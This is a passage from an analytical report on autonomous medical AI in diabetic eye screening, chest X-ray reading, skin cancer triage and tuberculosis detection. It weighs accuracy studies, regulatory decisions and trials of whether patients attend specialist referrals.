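Pinto and colleagues argue that NaIA-RD could safely do the first reading alone, because the GPs found no sight-threatening disease that it had missed. This is limited evidence, because the GPs were unlikely to find many of the software's mistakes. In a comparison using 122 of their earlier decisions, they had found only 43% of the referable patients, compared with 94% for the software. They also followed at least 94.6% of its recommendations not to refer, and nobody examined the patients whom both the GPs and the software had cleared.

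The paper also estimates that autonomous first reading would cut total readings to about a quarter. Only GPs would save time. NaIA-RD would have referred 26.9% of patients instead of 14.6%, so ophthalmologists would have had nearly twice as many exams to read.

### England, Scotland and Singapore

National programmes have mostly chosen, or are considering, designs in which negatives stand and people read the rest.

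| Country | What the software may clear | What people read | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Exams it classes as low risk | Everything else, plus a random 10% of the negatives | Proposed; people still do all the grading |
| Scotland | Readable exams with no retinopathy | Everything else | In use since 2011 |
| Singapore | Exams in which it finds no disease | Exams in which it finds disease | In national use |

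In England, a trained grader reads every exam. A second grader reads most of those with signs of disease and a random 10% of those without, and a third settles disagreements. Most patients with healthy-looking eyes therefore already get their result from one person's reading. A 2024 proposal would have software do the first reading and leave the later human steps in place. Keeping the third grader would protect patients against a single reader wrongly cancelling a referral.

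*Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Heydon, Egan and colleagues, 2021) tested EyeArt on 30,405 consecutive exams from three English programmes. The software ran alongside normal grading and did not affect anyone's care. It flagged or rejected about half the exams, including all 462 with moderate-to-severe or proliferative retinopathy.

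EyeArt cleared 15,314 exams, of which 17 showed referable disease at the macula. It also cleared 78 exams that the human graders considered ungradable. A random 10% check would on average catch about two of the 17 and eight of the 78, so it can show how often the software makes mistakes but will not catch most of them.

The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye* (2026) confirmed in May that the committee did not recommend automated grading, and invited comments until 3 August. The evidence review behind the consultation found that some but not all products were sensitive enough to try as the first grader. It found no randomised trial of software in that role, no recent British study of its cost, and no test of the full sequence of software followed by two levels of human grading.

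The review recommends a trial within the working service, perhaps with people rechecking more than 10% of the negative results at first. It also calls for research into how the people who do the second grading behave when software sends them their cases. Someone who sees one healthy eye after another may start to dismiss the software's warnings too quickly.

Scotland's software, iGradingM, can clear only patients with no visible retinopathy, while IDx-DR can also clear those with mild disease. The stricter limit gives Scotland a margin of safety, because a patient with mild retinopathy whom the software wrongly clears would usually have gone home anyway, but it also means that humans must read more images.

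iGradingM uses an older kind of machine learning, and the UK review found it less sensitive than human graders for retinopathy of any severity. Fleming, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, developed a newer system for the same job. According to Retinal Physician, tests on 11 years of past exams suggested that people would need to read about 44% of them, and that the system would detect 96.6% of visible disease.

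Singapore introduced its system, SELENA+, in stages. The Ministry of Health's *Efficacy of the SELENA+ system* (2021) describes a pilot whose first phase covered 38,215 cases. HealthXchange reports that SELENA+ now processes all diabetic eye screening at the country's polyclinics (public primary care centres), and that an eye care provider regrades the images when the system finds disease. Synapxe, the national health technology agency, says in *About SELENA+* that the system could cut workload by up to 50%, and one economic model estimated a 20% saving in screening costs.

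### Full autonomy or a human reader

Supporters of full autonomy point out that it needs no graders and gives an answer before the patient leaves. 焦作网's *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (2026) reports that researchers from a Tanzanian trial suggest an immediate result helped patients reach a specialist because staff could advise them face to face. Rich countries also have too few doctors. In *AAO 2026*, Bonavitacola (2026) describes a talk by Grayson Armstrong, an ophthalmologist at Mass General Brigham, who cited Boston as a city where people might assume there are enough doctors to deal with unequal access to care.

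The argument for autonomous screening is strongest where patients would otherwise not be screened. Where human graders are available, some of the benefit credited to autonomy may come from having a camera in the clinic. In a US trial in young people described in Retinal Physician, everyone offered an AI exam on the spot completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye care provider. A clinic that photographed patients and sent the images to a remote grader might achieve a similar completion rate, but patients would have to wait for their results.

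Advocates of human reading put more weight on false alarms. Dow and colleagues argue that rereading the positives and the rejected exams would reserve specialist appointments for people who need them and let existing remote-reading programmes keep using their staff and equipment. They expect software to take on more of the work as its specificity improves and primary care clinics use drops more often. Rudnicka and colleagues also recommend using software to sort exams for human graders. According to Retinal Physician, surveys of patients and practitioners found support for AI screening on condition that people keep overseeing it.

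US clinics that want a human reader in the loop may have to design the arrangement themselves. In 2023, Dow and colleagues knew of no diagnostic device that the FDA had authorised for use in this way.

A clinic can combine the two approaches. If people check only the positive results, most patients can still learn immediately that they need no referral. The flagged patients, who most need to act, would have to wait for the check. The clinic could give them the provisional result and book the appointment straight away, then cancel it if two readers agree that the eye is healthy.

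The Stanford counts suggest that, for many clinics, the rejected exams are the best place to start human review. Reviewing the positives too is worthwhile if appointments are scarce and the readers are good enough to keep nearly all the correct referrals.

Neither step finds the disease that the software misses, and having people read the negative exams to find it is expensive when disease is rare. With the US trial's accuracy and a prevalence of 5%, a perfect reader would have to read about 140 negative exams to find one missed case. At a prevalence of 24%, the reader would have to read about 23, so clinics where DR is common have the strongest reason to pay for this check.

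## Autonomous results in chest X-ray, skin cancer and tuberculosis screening

Software also works without a human reader in three other fields, where its results have different consequences than in eye screening. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, signs off chest X-rays that it classifies as normal. DERM, from Skin Analytics in London, can discharge people from urgent skin cancer referrals when their lesions look benign. Several other products read chest X-rays to select people for laboratory tuberculosis (TB) tests. False alarms are a much smaller problem in some of these fields than in others, which largely determines how readily the software can flag possible disease.

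### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

If ChestLink finds nothing abnormal in an adult chest X-ray, it issues a normal report and no radiologist sees the film. All other films go to the radiologist, with labels for up to 75 kinds of finding, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. ChestLink received its European certificate in 2022, in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class for medical devices. Sectra's *Oxipit* calls it the first autonomous chest X-ray analysis system certified at that level. Sectra, an imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

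This task is much broader than eye screening, because IDx-DR screens for one disease, while a normal chest X-ray report covers everything a radiologist would be expected to notice, including tumours, infections and broken ribs. It is easier in one way, though, because ChestLink can pass any film it can't classify with confidence to someone who would have read it anyway.

Louis Plesner and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* reports that ChestLink could have removed up to 28% of the normal films from radiologists' workload. It recognised 99.1% of the abnormal films, compared with 72.3% for the hospitals' radiology reports, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*.

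About 430 of the films were normal and 1,100 abnormal. The percentages imply that ChestLink would have reported about 120 normal films and 10 abnormal ones as normal, so roughly one in 13 of its normal reports would have been wrong. The radiologists' reports missed abnormalities in about 300 films. Plesner said the team found no major mistakes by the software.

The comparison probably makes the radiologists look worse than they were. A radiologist may leave an old scar or a known heart condition out of a report because it doesn't matter to the doctor who ordered the X-ray, but a study that includes every abnormality would count this as a miss. It would be better to compare the number of serious findings missed.

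ChestLink would also have saved little work, removing only about 8% of all the films, because most of the patients had something wrong with them. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, a later study at several centres, found that software could identify half of the normal films while remaining very sensitive to urgent findings. Since 29% of the study's films were normal, this would reduce the number of films radiologists had to read by about 15%. Unlike those who ran earlier studies, the researchers could choose the software's threshold.

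ChestLink can take over more of the reading at a clinic with healthier patients. Oxipit's *Knowledge hub* describes its routine use at Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic in Lithuania that takes over 2,700 chest X-rays a month. ChestLink reports up to 80% of the healthy films there. If about 47% of the clinic's films are normal, as in an earlier primary care study, ChestLink could report about 1,000 films a month without a radiologist reading them. The company's figure doesn't show how many of those films contain a missed abnormality. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has also adopted ChestLink, according to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*.

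A much larger British test compared ChestLink with 82,761 existing X-ray reports, 37,048 of them describing normal films, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. The test can show how often the software and the clinicians agree, but not which was right when they disagree, and the Danish results suggest that the reports themselves miss many findings.

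The double-reading study had to exclude films taken from front to back, because the software was not cleared for them. Hospitals often take such films of patients who are too ill to stand, so the software would be less useful on a ward with many of these patients. It also could not compare a film with the patient's earlier ones, as a radiologist would when deciding whether a shadow is new.

The same study also used the algorithm to check films after radiologists had reported them as usual. The software looked for findings they had missed, and an external radiologist reviewed the cases it flagged. This adds a check but saves no reading time. Such a system can catch overlooked findings, which account for 60–80% of radiologists' errors according to the study. It would not flag a nodule that the radiologist saw and wrongly called harmless.

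### How DERM came to discharge NHS patients

When a GP in England suspects skin cancer, they make an urgent referral, which should lead to cancer being confirmed or ruled out within 28 days. About 6% of these referrals lead to a cancer diagnosis, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). NICE advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use. Its guidance cites a 2021 report that found 659 consultant dermatologists in the English NHS and 159 vacant full-time posts.

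Trained staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens called a dermoscope. DERM then gives the lesion one of seven labels, choosing the most serious if several fit. If the label is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice to watch the lesion and come back if it changes. If DERM suspects cancer or a pre-cancerous growth, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do.

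According to Skin Analytics' *Regulatory Certification*, DERM received a European certificate in February 2025 as a Class III device, the highest risk class. The certificate allows DERM to act without a human check, but NICE's committee at first recommended only more research. NICE warned in its draft that DERM could misdiagnose one in 20 melanomas, the most dangerous common skin cancer, and wrongly discharge those patients.

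After an appeal, a NICE panel ruled that the committee had not followed the institute's own framework for early decisions. The panel changed the recommendation on those grounds, without new evidence that DERM missed fewer cancers. Since May 2025 the NHS has been able to use DERM for three years under these conditions:

- Skin Analytics has to collect evidence on DERM's accuracy and its effect on dermatologists' workload. NICE can withdraw the guidance if this falls behind.
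- A clinician reviews the result for every patient with black or brown skin.
- Services monitor DERM's accuracy regularly.
- Services add other safeguards where necessary, such as human review for more patients.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients must give informed consent. It advises hospitals to consider starting with a second reader, a clinician who checks DERM's results, and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Each hospital has to decide what counts as local confidence.

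Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* tells hospitals that only the company has a duty to collect the required evidence and that they do not have to take part. It also notes that NICE's measures to reduce risk are guidance, which hospitals can consider locally. The company is therefore responsible for collecting the data that will decide whether it keeps its market, though NHS England has set up an independent group to oversee the data.

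The NHS is expanding its use of DERM before the three years end. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the NHS began introducing it at all 18 hospital trusts in South East England, which serve nine million people. Another 25 trusts already used it. Skin Analytics says that DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients and found more than 25,000 cancers.

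### How many skin cancers DERM misses

DERM finds most skin cancers and is not clearly worse at this than dermatologists. The table gives the main estimates. DERM-005 and DERM-003 are comparative studies that NICE considered. The pooled result comes from *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026), and the Salford figures come from *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026).

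| Study | DERM's sensitivity | Dermatologists' sensitivity | DERM's specificity | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-005, against remote dermatologists | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| DERM-003, against dermatologists in person | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| Pooled studies | 96.1% | – | 65.4% | – |
| Salford, biopsied lesions only | 95.3% | 88.5% | 21% | 61% |

In both DERM-005 and DERM-003, the confidence intervals for DERM's sensitivity and the dermatologists' sensitivity overlap, and neither study formally tested whether DERM was as good as the dermatologists. DERM was much worse at recognising harmless lesions than dermatologists who saw patients in person, so it would discharge fewer patients than dermatologists would if they had time to see everyone.

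The Salford dermatologists' 88.5% is the share of cancers for which they listed cancer as the first diagnosis on the biopsy request. Counting the other 11.5% as missed is misleading, because the dermatologists were worried enough to order a biopsy in every case and would have found those cancers too. The specificities are also unrepresentative, because lesions that looked clearly harmless did not get a biopsy.

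The Salford study is the most useful for judging autonomous discharge because a dermatologist checked every patient DERM would have sent home. The hospital's first three months with DERM covered 1,230 lesions. DERM sent 711 straight to an in-person appointment, and a dermatologist reviewed the images of the other 519. Of these, 208 had images unsuitable for DERM, so it apparently would have discharged the remaining 311.

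The reviewing dermatologists agreed with discharge for 231 of the 311 and called in the other 80. Of those 80, 35 had a biopsy and four had cancer. Three of the cancers were basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread, and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread.

Four in 311 is about one in 78, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from one in 30 to nearly one in 300. The count also depends on the dermatologists having been right about the 231 patients who never had a biopsy.

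The company's own monitoring suggests a lower rate. Stanciuc reports that DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out cancer, which would mean that one in 200 discharged patients has it. Skin Analytics expects the South East programme to free about 27,000 appointments a year. If each freed appointment means one discharged patient, about 135 people a year would be discharged with an undetected cancer. Dermatologists would miss some of these cancers too, so the added risk depends on how DERM's miss rate compares with theirs, which nobody has measured well.

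Three more Salford patients had cancers that DERM labelled actinic keratosis, a pre-cancerous patch of sun damage. One of the cancers was an invasive melanoma. All three patients saw a dermatologist, because Salford gives patients with that label an appointment. Earnshaw and colleagues point out that another hospital might treat the label as low priority, and the patient with melanoma would then have waited longer. A hospital can therefore make DERM less safe by changing what happens after each label, even if the software stays the same.

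### Missing data and excluded lesions

The company's early case for removing the second reader relied on data from Birmingham and West Suffolk, where an improved version of DERM had marked 1,783 patients as eligible for discharge and none had a recorded cancer. In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) gave several reasons to doubt this result. One of the three had received fees from a company active in skin imaging.

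Anderson and colleagues' most serious objection is that the data may not yet have included some cancers. Between the earlier and later versions of DERM, the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. A software change should not reduce the share of GP-referred patients who have cancer this much. They suggest that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result when the company counted the cancers. If so, the company could have counted patients with cancer as healthy.

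The company had also left atypical moles out of its analysis of benign lesions. Atypical moles are among the hardest to tell from melanoma, and the improved DERM classed only 78 of the 193 at Birmingham as non-malignant. Leaving them out made DERM's specificity look better, though it did not hide any missed cancers. The missing outcomes are a bigger problem because they affect the claim that discharge is safe.

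DERM assessed only 10,925 of the 14,500 cases in that study. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible, according to the company's later NHS data. At Salford, DERM could not assess children, patients with four or more lesions, or lesions that were:

- larger than 2.3 cm, ulcerated or already biopsied
- under hair, tattoos or scars
- on the genitals, mucous membranes, palms or soles.

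These patients go to a human reader or a dermatologist, so excluding them is a safeguard. It also means the figures in the table describe an easier group of lesions than GPs refer. The limit on palms and soles most affects people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, who are more likely to have lesions there.

There is little evidence on how accurate DERM is in black or brown skin. Nobody in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1% of people in DERM-005 did. Skin Analytics' data show no missed cancers in patients with the darkest skin types, but skin cancer is rare in these groups and the numbers are small. The company argues that clinicians are also less accurate in these patients and more often put them on a routine waiting list, where they can wait up to a year. Human review might therefore not protect them much, but it requires little extra work because only 2–4% of patients are discharge candidates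 with these skin types.

In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced certification for DERM Zero, which uses a standard smartphone without a dermoscope. NICE had concluded that DERM's accuracy depends on trained staff taking good photographs, so results from dermoscope images are weak evidence of how accurate DERM Zero will be.

### Whether the second reader is worth keeping

Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature. Independent reviewers for NICE estimated that if DERM alone has a sensitivity of 95%, a second reader could raise it to about 98%. Skin Analytics estimates that a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 by removing the second reader.

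Those two estimates give a rough cost for each extra cancer the check finds. If 6% of the 10,000 patients have cancer, three percentage points of sensitivity amount to 18 cancers. Each would require about 50 appointments and cost the hospital about £3,300. That looks reasonable for melanoma but less so for a slow-growing basal cell carcinoma, and the figures don't distinguish between the two.

The second readers may also be too cautious. In the Birmingham and West Suffolk data, they overturned 40–50% of the discharges that DERM proposed, apparently without finding a cancer among the patients assessed by its later version. In Navarre, by contrast, GPs cancelled many correct referrals for eye disease. The second readers' caution is understandable, since a dermatologist may feel lasting guilt over wrongly discharging a patient with melanoma, while calling in a healthy patient only uses up an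 appointment.

Dermatologists also have objections that higher sensitivity would not resolve. In the NICE guidance, clinical experts said that a doctor who sees the patient can examine the rest of the skin and find lesions the GP did not notice, though they accepted that few hospitals now have time to do this. They also worried about patients whose lesions are harmless but need treatment. DERM recognises only a few kinds of benign lesion, and a patient with a painful skin disease might simply move from the urgent queue to the routine one, which could shift work between waiting lists without reducing it.

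The savings may also vary by site. In an evaluation of DERM summarised by NIHR ARC KSS, a regional health research body, the economic model showed higher costs and worse health at two sites, but lower costs at two others. Walton and colleagues found substantial resistance among patients and clinicians to using AI without a dermatologist. Patients in one set of interviews liked getting a quick answer, and some found a clinician's review reassuring.

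### Tuberculosis software and the laboratory test

The World Health Organization (WHO) goes further than NICE in letting software replace people. It says software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays for TB in people aged 15 and over. WHO recommends this both for screening, where a team tests people whether or not they feel ill, and for triage, where a clinic decides which patients need further tests. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

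WHO first made the recommendation in 2021, after analysing the accuracy of three products. By June 2025, all three had newer versions and many competitors had entered the market. That month WHO approved six products, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO (2025) kept the wording of the recommendation unchanged in its guideline on TB and other conditions.

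The greater freedom makes sense partly because many places with a lot of TB have few radiologists, so the alternative to software may be no X-ray screening. It also makes sense because a positive result leads to a laboratory test, usually on sputum, which can correct a false alarm before the patient starts months of treatment. However, a negative result doesn't lead to a test that could catch a missed case.

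Most of these products score each film, and the programme chooses the score above which people get the laboratory test. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) stresses that the software's value depends on this threshold and the capacity for confirmatory tests, as well as on accuracy.

Suppose a team X-rays 1,000 people, ten of whom have TB. A low threshold flags 300 people, nine of whom have TB, and a higher one flags 100, seven of whom have it. If the team can afford 300 laboratory tests, it finds two more cases with the low threshold. If it can afford only 100 and tests flagged people in the order they arrive, it finds about three cases with the low threshold and seven with the higher one.

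A threshold that works in one country can fail in another, even if both have the same number of tests, because the X-ray machines and the people screened differ. A new version of the software can also shift the scores. A programme therefore needs to set its threshold locally, by giving an initial group both an X-ray and a laboratory test and counting how many cases each threshold would have found.

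As in eye screening, testing only flagged people would not reveal the cases the system missed, so the initial group has to include people with low scores. This gets expensive when the disease is rare, but the programme could reduce the cost by testing everyone who scores above a low threshold and a random sample of the rest.

Some of the differences between people are predictable from how TB looks on an X-ray:

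- **Past TB.** Healed disease leaves scars that can resemble active disease, so former patients are likely to get more false alarms.
- **Age.** Older people have more scars and more of other lung diseases, which should have a similar effect.
- **HIV.** In advanced HIV infection the immune system reacts weakly, so someone with active TB can have a nearly normal film. Software that depends on the film may then miss the disease.

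A programme that uses one threshold for everyone may therefore use many of its tests on former patients while missing people with HIV. It could set separate thresholds, or send some groups straight to the laboratory test. Even a low X-ray threshold can still miss people with tuberculosis whose films look normal. WHO also allows programmes to screen people with HIV by measuring C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood, with a cut-off of 5 mg/L.

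### How the three compare with eye screening

| | Eye screening (US) | ChestLink | DERM | TB software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a positive triggers | An appointment with an eye specialist | A radiologist reads the film | A dermatologist reviews the images | A laboratory test |
| What a negative ends | The search for DR until next year | The reading of the film | The urgent cancer referral | The search for TB, perhaps until another screening round |
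| When a miss might surface | At the next yearly screen, if the patient attends | When symptoms persist or someone takes another film | When the patient notices a change and returns | When symptoms appear or get worse |
| Who checks the negatives | Usually nobody | No radiologist, though the doctor who ordered the film may look at it | A second reader at first, and throughout for black or brown skin | Usually nobody |

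ChestLink is the clearest example of how the consequences of a false alarm affect what software can safely do. In Denmark it failed to clear 72% of normal films. That rate would make it useless in an eye clinic that refers every positive, but it was still an improvement for a radiology department, where radiologists would have read those films anyway. ChestLink can therefore be limited to signing off the films it classifies as normal with the highest confidence.

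ChestLink and DERM also replace a human reading, so a hospital should compare their error rates with those of its own doctors. A TB programme in a place with no radiologist may reasonably compare its software with no X-ray screening at all.

Several problems seen in eye screening also occur here. Skin and chest software cannot assess some patients, who may be harder to diagnose than the rest. Accuracy figures based on biopsies or laboratory tests leave out disease in people who were never tested. The benefit also varies between patient populations, as the difference between the Danish and Lithuanian figures for ChestLink suggests.

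The FDA accepted some missed eye disease partly because patients are rescreened every year. ChestLink and DERM do not schedule a repeat exam, so a patient whose disease is missed has to notice that something is wrong. Patients may notice a growing mole if it is somewhere they can see, but early lung cancer often causes no symptoms, and people with untreated TB can infect others before they feel ill enough to seek help.

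Human review of negatives may therefore be more useful in skin cancer than in eye screening. Salford's dermatologists found missed disease nearly twice as often as a perfect reader of negative eye exams would if 5% of patients had eye disease. Most patients with missed eye disease could also safely wait longer than someone with a missed melanoma.

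## Getting referred patients to a specialist

A correct positive result can protect a patient's sight only if a specialist then examines her and, if necessary, treats her. In a Tanzanian trial published in 2026 in *The Lancet Global Health*, fewer than four in ten people with referable disease had seen a specialist within eight weeks of screening, even in the group with the higher attendance rate.

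### Where programmes lose patients

A patient whom the software correctly flags can still drop out at several points, including before anyone tells her the result. Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues (2024) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* that Tanzania has no widely available postal service and that many older and poorer patients have little or no access to a phone. A programme that grades photographs after these patients have left the clinic may never reach them.

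A referred patient then needs an appointment, and the wait can be long. At Stanford, the median was 53 days. Some patients who could get an appointment don't go. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) summarises a US study in which such patients had not known they needed the visit, had trouble with language or scheduling, or feared the diagnosis. Those who do go may need many visits for treatment, since injections into the eye often continue for months.

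### The Tanzanian trial

From 2010 to 2020, a mobile team photographed patients' eyes at diabetes clinics across the Kilimanjaro region, and a trainee ophthalmologist at the referral hospital graded the pictures, usually a few weeks later. Only 42% of the patients referred with possible sight-threatening disease went to the hospital. Cleland and colleagues designed the trial to test whether more patients would go if they got their results immediately.

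The trial enrolled 2,378 people at 24 hospitals and randomly assigned each person to an AI group or a standard group. Staff gave everyone dilating drops and took two photographs of each eye. In the AI group, the SELENA+ software graded the photographs on the spot, and a member of the screening team explained the result face to face. In the standard group, a trainee graded the photographs at the referral hospital, and patients got the result by phone, typically after two to four weeks. Staff used the same counselling script for both groups.

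In the AI group, 35.9% of people with referable disease attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the standard group, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Those who attended took an average of 10.9 days to do so in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group.

Under the protocol, British graders decide who has referable disease, and people with ungradable photographs also count as referable. The percentages cover all referable people, including any the software or the trainee missed. The protocol expected about 266 referable people in each group. If the real numbers were similar, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 10 to 25 percentage points, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

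Attendance was still poor, even in the AI group, which fell short of the 42% the team had assumed for the standard group. That assumption matched attendance in the earlier programme, and the team had hoped for 56% with AI. Part of the reason for the shortfall may be that the 42% was a share of referred patients, whereas the trial's percentages also include people who had the disease but weren't referred.

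The trial was too small to show whether more people got treatment or kept their sight. The Tanzanian Ministry of Health, which collaborated on the trial, has still committed to using AI in eye screening in several regions. That seems reasonable, since about twice as many of the people who needed a specialist went to one under the AI pathway.

### Missed by the test or lost afterwards

Among 100 people with referable disease, a test with 87% sensitivity, as IDx-DR had in its US trial, would miss 13. In the better Tanzanian group, 64 of every 100 had not reached a specialist at eight weeks. Those 64 include people the software missed, so adding the 13 would count some people twice.

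If the test in Tanzania had missed 13 of 100 people who needed a specialist, and none of those 13 saw one, the other 87 would have been correctly referred. Of those 87, 36 went and 51 did not. About four times as many people would have gone without specialist care after a correct result as after a wrong one.

| Change to the programme | People correctly referred | People who reach a specialist |
|---|---|---|
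| None: 87% sensitivity, 41% of referred patients attend | 87 | 36 |
| The test finds every case | 100 | 41 |
| 60% of referred patients attend | 87 | 52 |
| 80% of referred patients attend | 87 | 70 |

Raising attendance from 41% to 48% would get as many people to a specialist as a perfect test would. A few phone calls a week might achieve that, and they would cost much less than developing better software.

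Some of the 64 may have attended later. In a US programme that used EyeArt, attendance rose from 33% at three months to 55% at twelve months. But a patient with advanced disease can lose sight while waiting.

### Why more people attended

The trial randomised the whole pathway, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the software's grading and how much from the conversation that followed. The International Centre for Eye Health suggests that the immediate result and face-to-face counselling may partly explain the gain.

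More accurate grading may have helped a little. The protocol describes limited training and quality control for the people who grade photographs, so the trainees may have missed patients whom SELENA+ would have referred. But accuracy is unlikely to explain most of the gap. SELENA+ found about 92% of referable disease in an earlier Zambian study that Cleland and colleagues cite, and its sensitivity was similar in the comparison of four systems in Tanzania. If it did as well in the trial, and correctly referred patients were equally likely to attend in both groups, the trainees must have missed more than half of the cases for accuracy to explain the whole difference.

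The wait for a result probably mattered more. A patient who heard after two to four weeks had only four to six weeks left to see a specialist before she counted as a non-attender. Cleland and colleagues chose an eight-week limit because a shorter one could have favoured the AI group, but some of that advantage may remain. The delay also explains much of the difference in how soon patients saw a specialist. Subtracting two to four weeks from the other group's 36.9 days leaves roughly 9 to 23 days between result and visit, compared with 10.9 days in the AI group.

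The conversation itself may also have helped. The team had earlier interviewed 300 patients and found that they were more likely to go to the hospital if they knew where it was and understood that retinopathy is treatable. A health worker in the room can check that the patient has understood both, which is harder for a caller reading the same script and impossible if nobody answers.

A Rwandan trial called RAIDERS comes closer to separating these effects. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*. The trial used software to decide who was eligible for referral, then randomised only those people. Half got the result immediately, and the others got their referral advice three to five days later, after a human had graded the photographs.

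The trial screened 827 people and randomised 275. Within a year, 51.5% of the immediate group (about 70 people) and 39.6% of the delayed group (about 55) had attended. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the observed difference.

In RAIDERS, the software had flagged everyone in both groups, so better detection cannot explain the gain. Leigh and colleagues attribute it to faster results. They are probably mostly right, but the immediate group also got a colour-coded report in person, while the delayed group got a text message and a phone call.

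A human grader could have the same effect on attendance by reading photographs while the patient waits, either in the clinic or over a live link, but few clinics can arrange that. The software may improve attendance mainly by letting ordinary staff discuss the referral with patients during the screening visit.

### Exams and follow-up in the ACCESS trial

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes the US ACCESS trial, which tested whether an eye exam during a diabetes appointment would close the gap in screening. The trial randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. One group had an IDx-DR exam on the spot, while the other got a referral to an eye care provider and a scripted talk about why the exam mattered.

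All 81 people in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the control group within six months. This is strong evidence that removing the second appointment gets more young people tested, though a camera and a person reading the images remotely might do the same.

The follow-up figures are much weaker evidence. The software flagged 25 people, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the control group, the same 18 people as before. But the flagged patients had just heard that they had eye disease, while staff had told everyone in the control group to get a routine check. Randomisation made the original groups comparable, but not these 25 patients and the whole control group.

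Many of the 25 referred patients probably had healthy eyes. A retina specialist who reviewed the images put the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%. By those figures, about 10 referrals were correct and 15 were false alarms. The trial used the software outside its US authorisation, which did not cover people aged 21 or under.

Even so, the AI exam seems to have made better use of specialists' time. At least 16 people in the AI group and 18 in the control group saw an eye care provider, so the number of visits may have been similar. None of the 18 had diabetic eye disease. If flagged patients with the disease attended as often as those without it, about six of the 16 in the AI group had the disease.

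### Testing and attendance at Johns Hopkins

Johns Hopkins began using autonomous eye exams in some of its primary care clinics in 2020. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients with diabetes who had a yearly eye test rose from 46.1% to 54.5% at these clinics and stayed at about 40% at the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the share rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the clinics with autonomous exams than at the others. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at the clinics with autonomous exams and fell slightly elsewhere.

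Nobody randomised the clinics, and the pandemic disrupted care during the same period. The count also appears to include any patient who took the AI exam, even if it gave no result. About half of the exams in one early group of Johns Hopkins patients gave no result, so the share of patients who learned anything about their eyes may have risen by less.

More testing and more referrals do not necessarily mean that more patients see a specialist. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026), researcher T. Y. Alvin Liu gives this as the reason the team went on to study attendance. Leong and colleagues looked back at 3,745 adults whom primary care clinics had referred to the health system's eye institute, some through the AI software and others by a clinician in the usual way. The Ophthalmologist reports that patients referred through the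 software were more likely to attend, particularly African American patients.

The researchers matched patients on demographic and medical characteristics, but matching cannot account for what patients had heard. Everyone in the AI pathway had a positive result or a failed exam, while a patient with an ordinary referral may have heard only that the yearly check was due. The result is encouraging for a group that often gets eye care late, but it does not show that the software caused the increase.

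### The pooled evidence

Leigh and colleagues combined the results of RAIDERS, ACCESS and four non-randomised studies. Referred patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend with AI screening as without it (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), an absolute gain of 24 percentage points. They rated this evidence as low certainty, partly because the studies' results differed far more than chance would explain. Their search ended in February 2025, before the results of the Tanzanian trial came out.

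| Study | What the researchers randomised | Attended, AI group | Attended, comparison group | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | The whole screening pathway | 35.9% | 18.2% | 8 weeks |
| Rwanda (RAIDERS) | When flagged patients got the result | 51.5% | 39.6% | 12 months |
| US young people (ACCESS) | An AI exam or a routine referral | 64% of positives | 22% of everyone | 6 months |
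| China | Nothing | 77.8% | 58.4% | 2 weeks |
| US primary care, EyeArt | Nothing | 55.4% | 18.7% | 12 months |
| Stanford | Nothing | 35.5% | 12.0% | 90 days |
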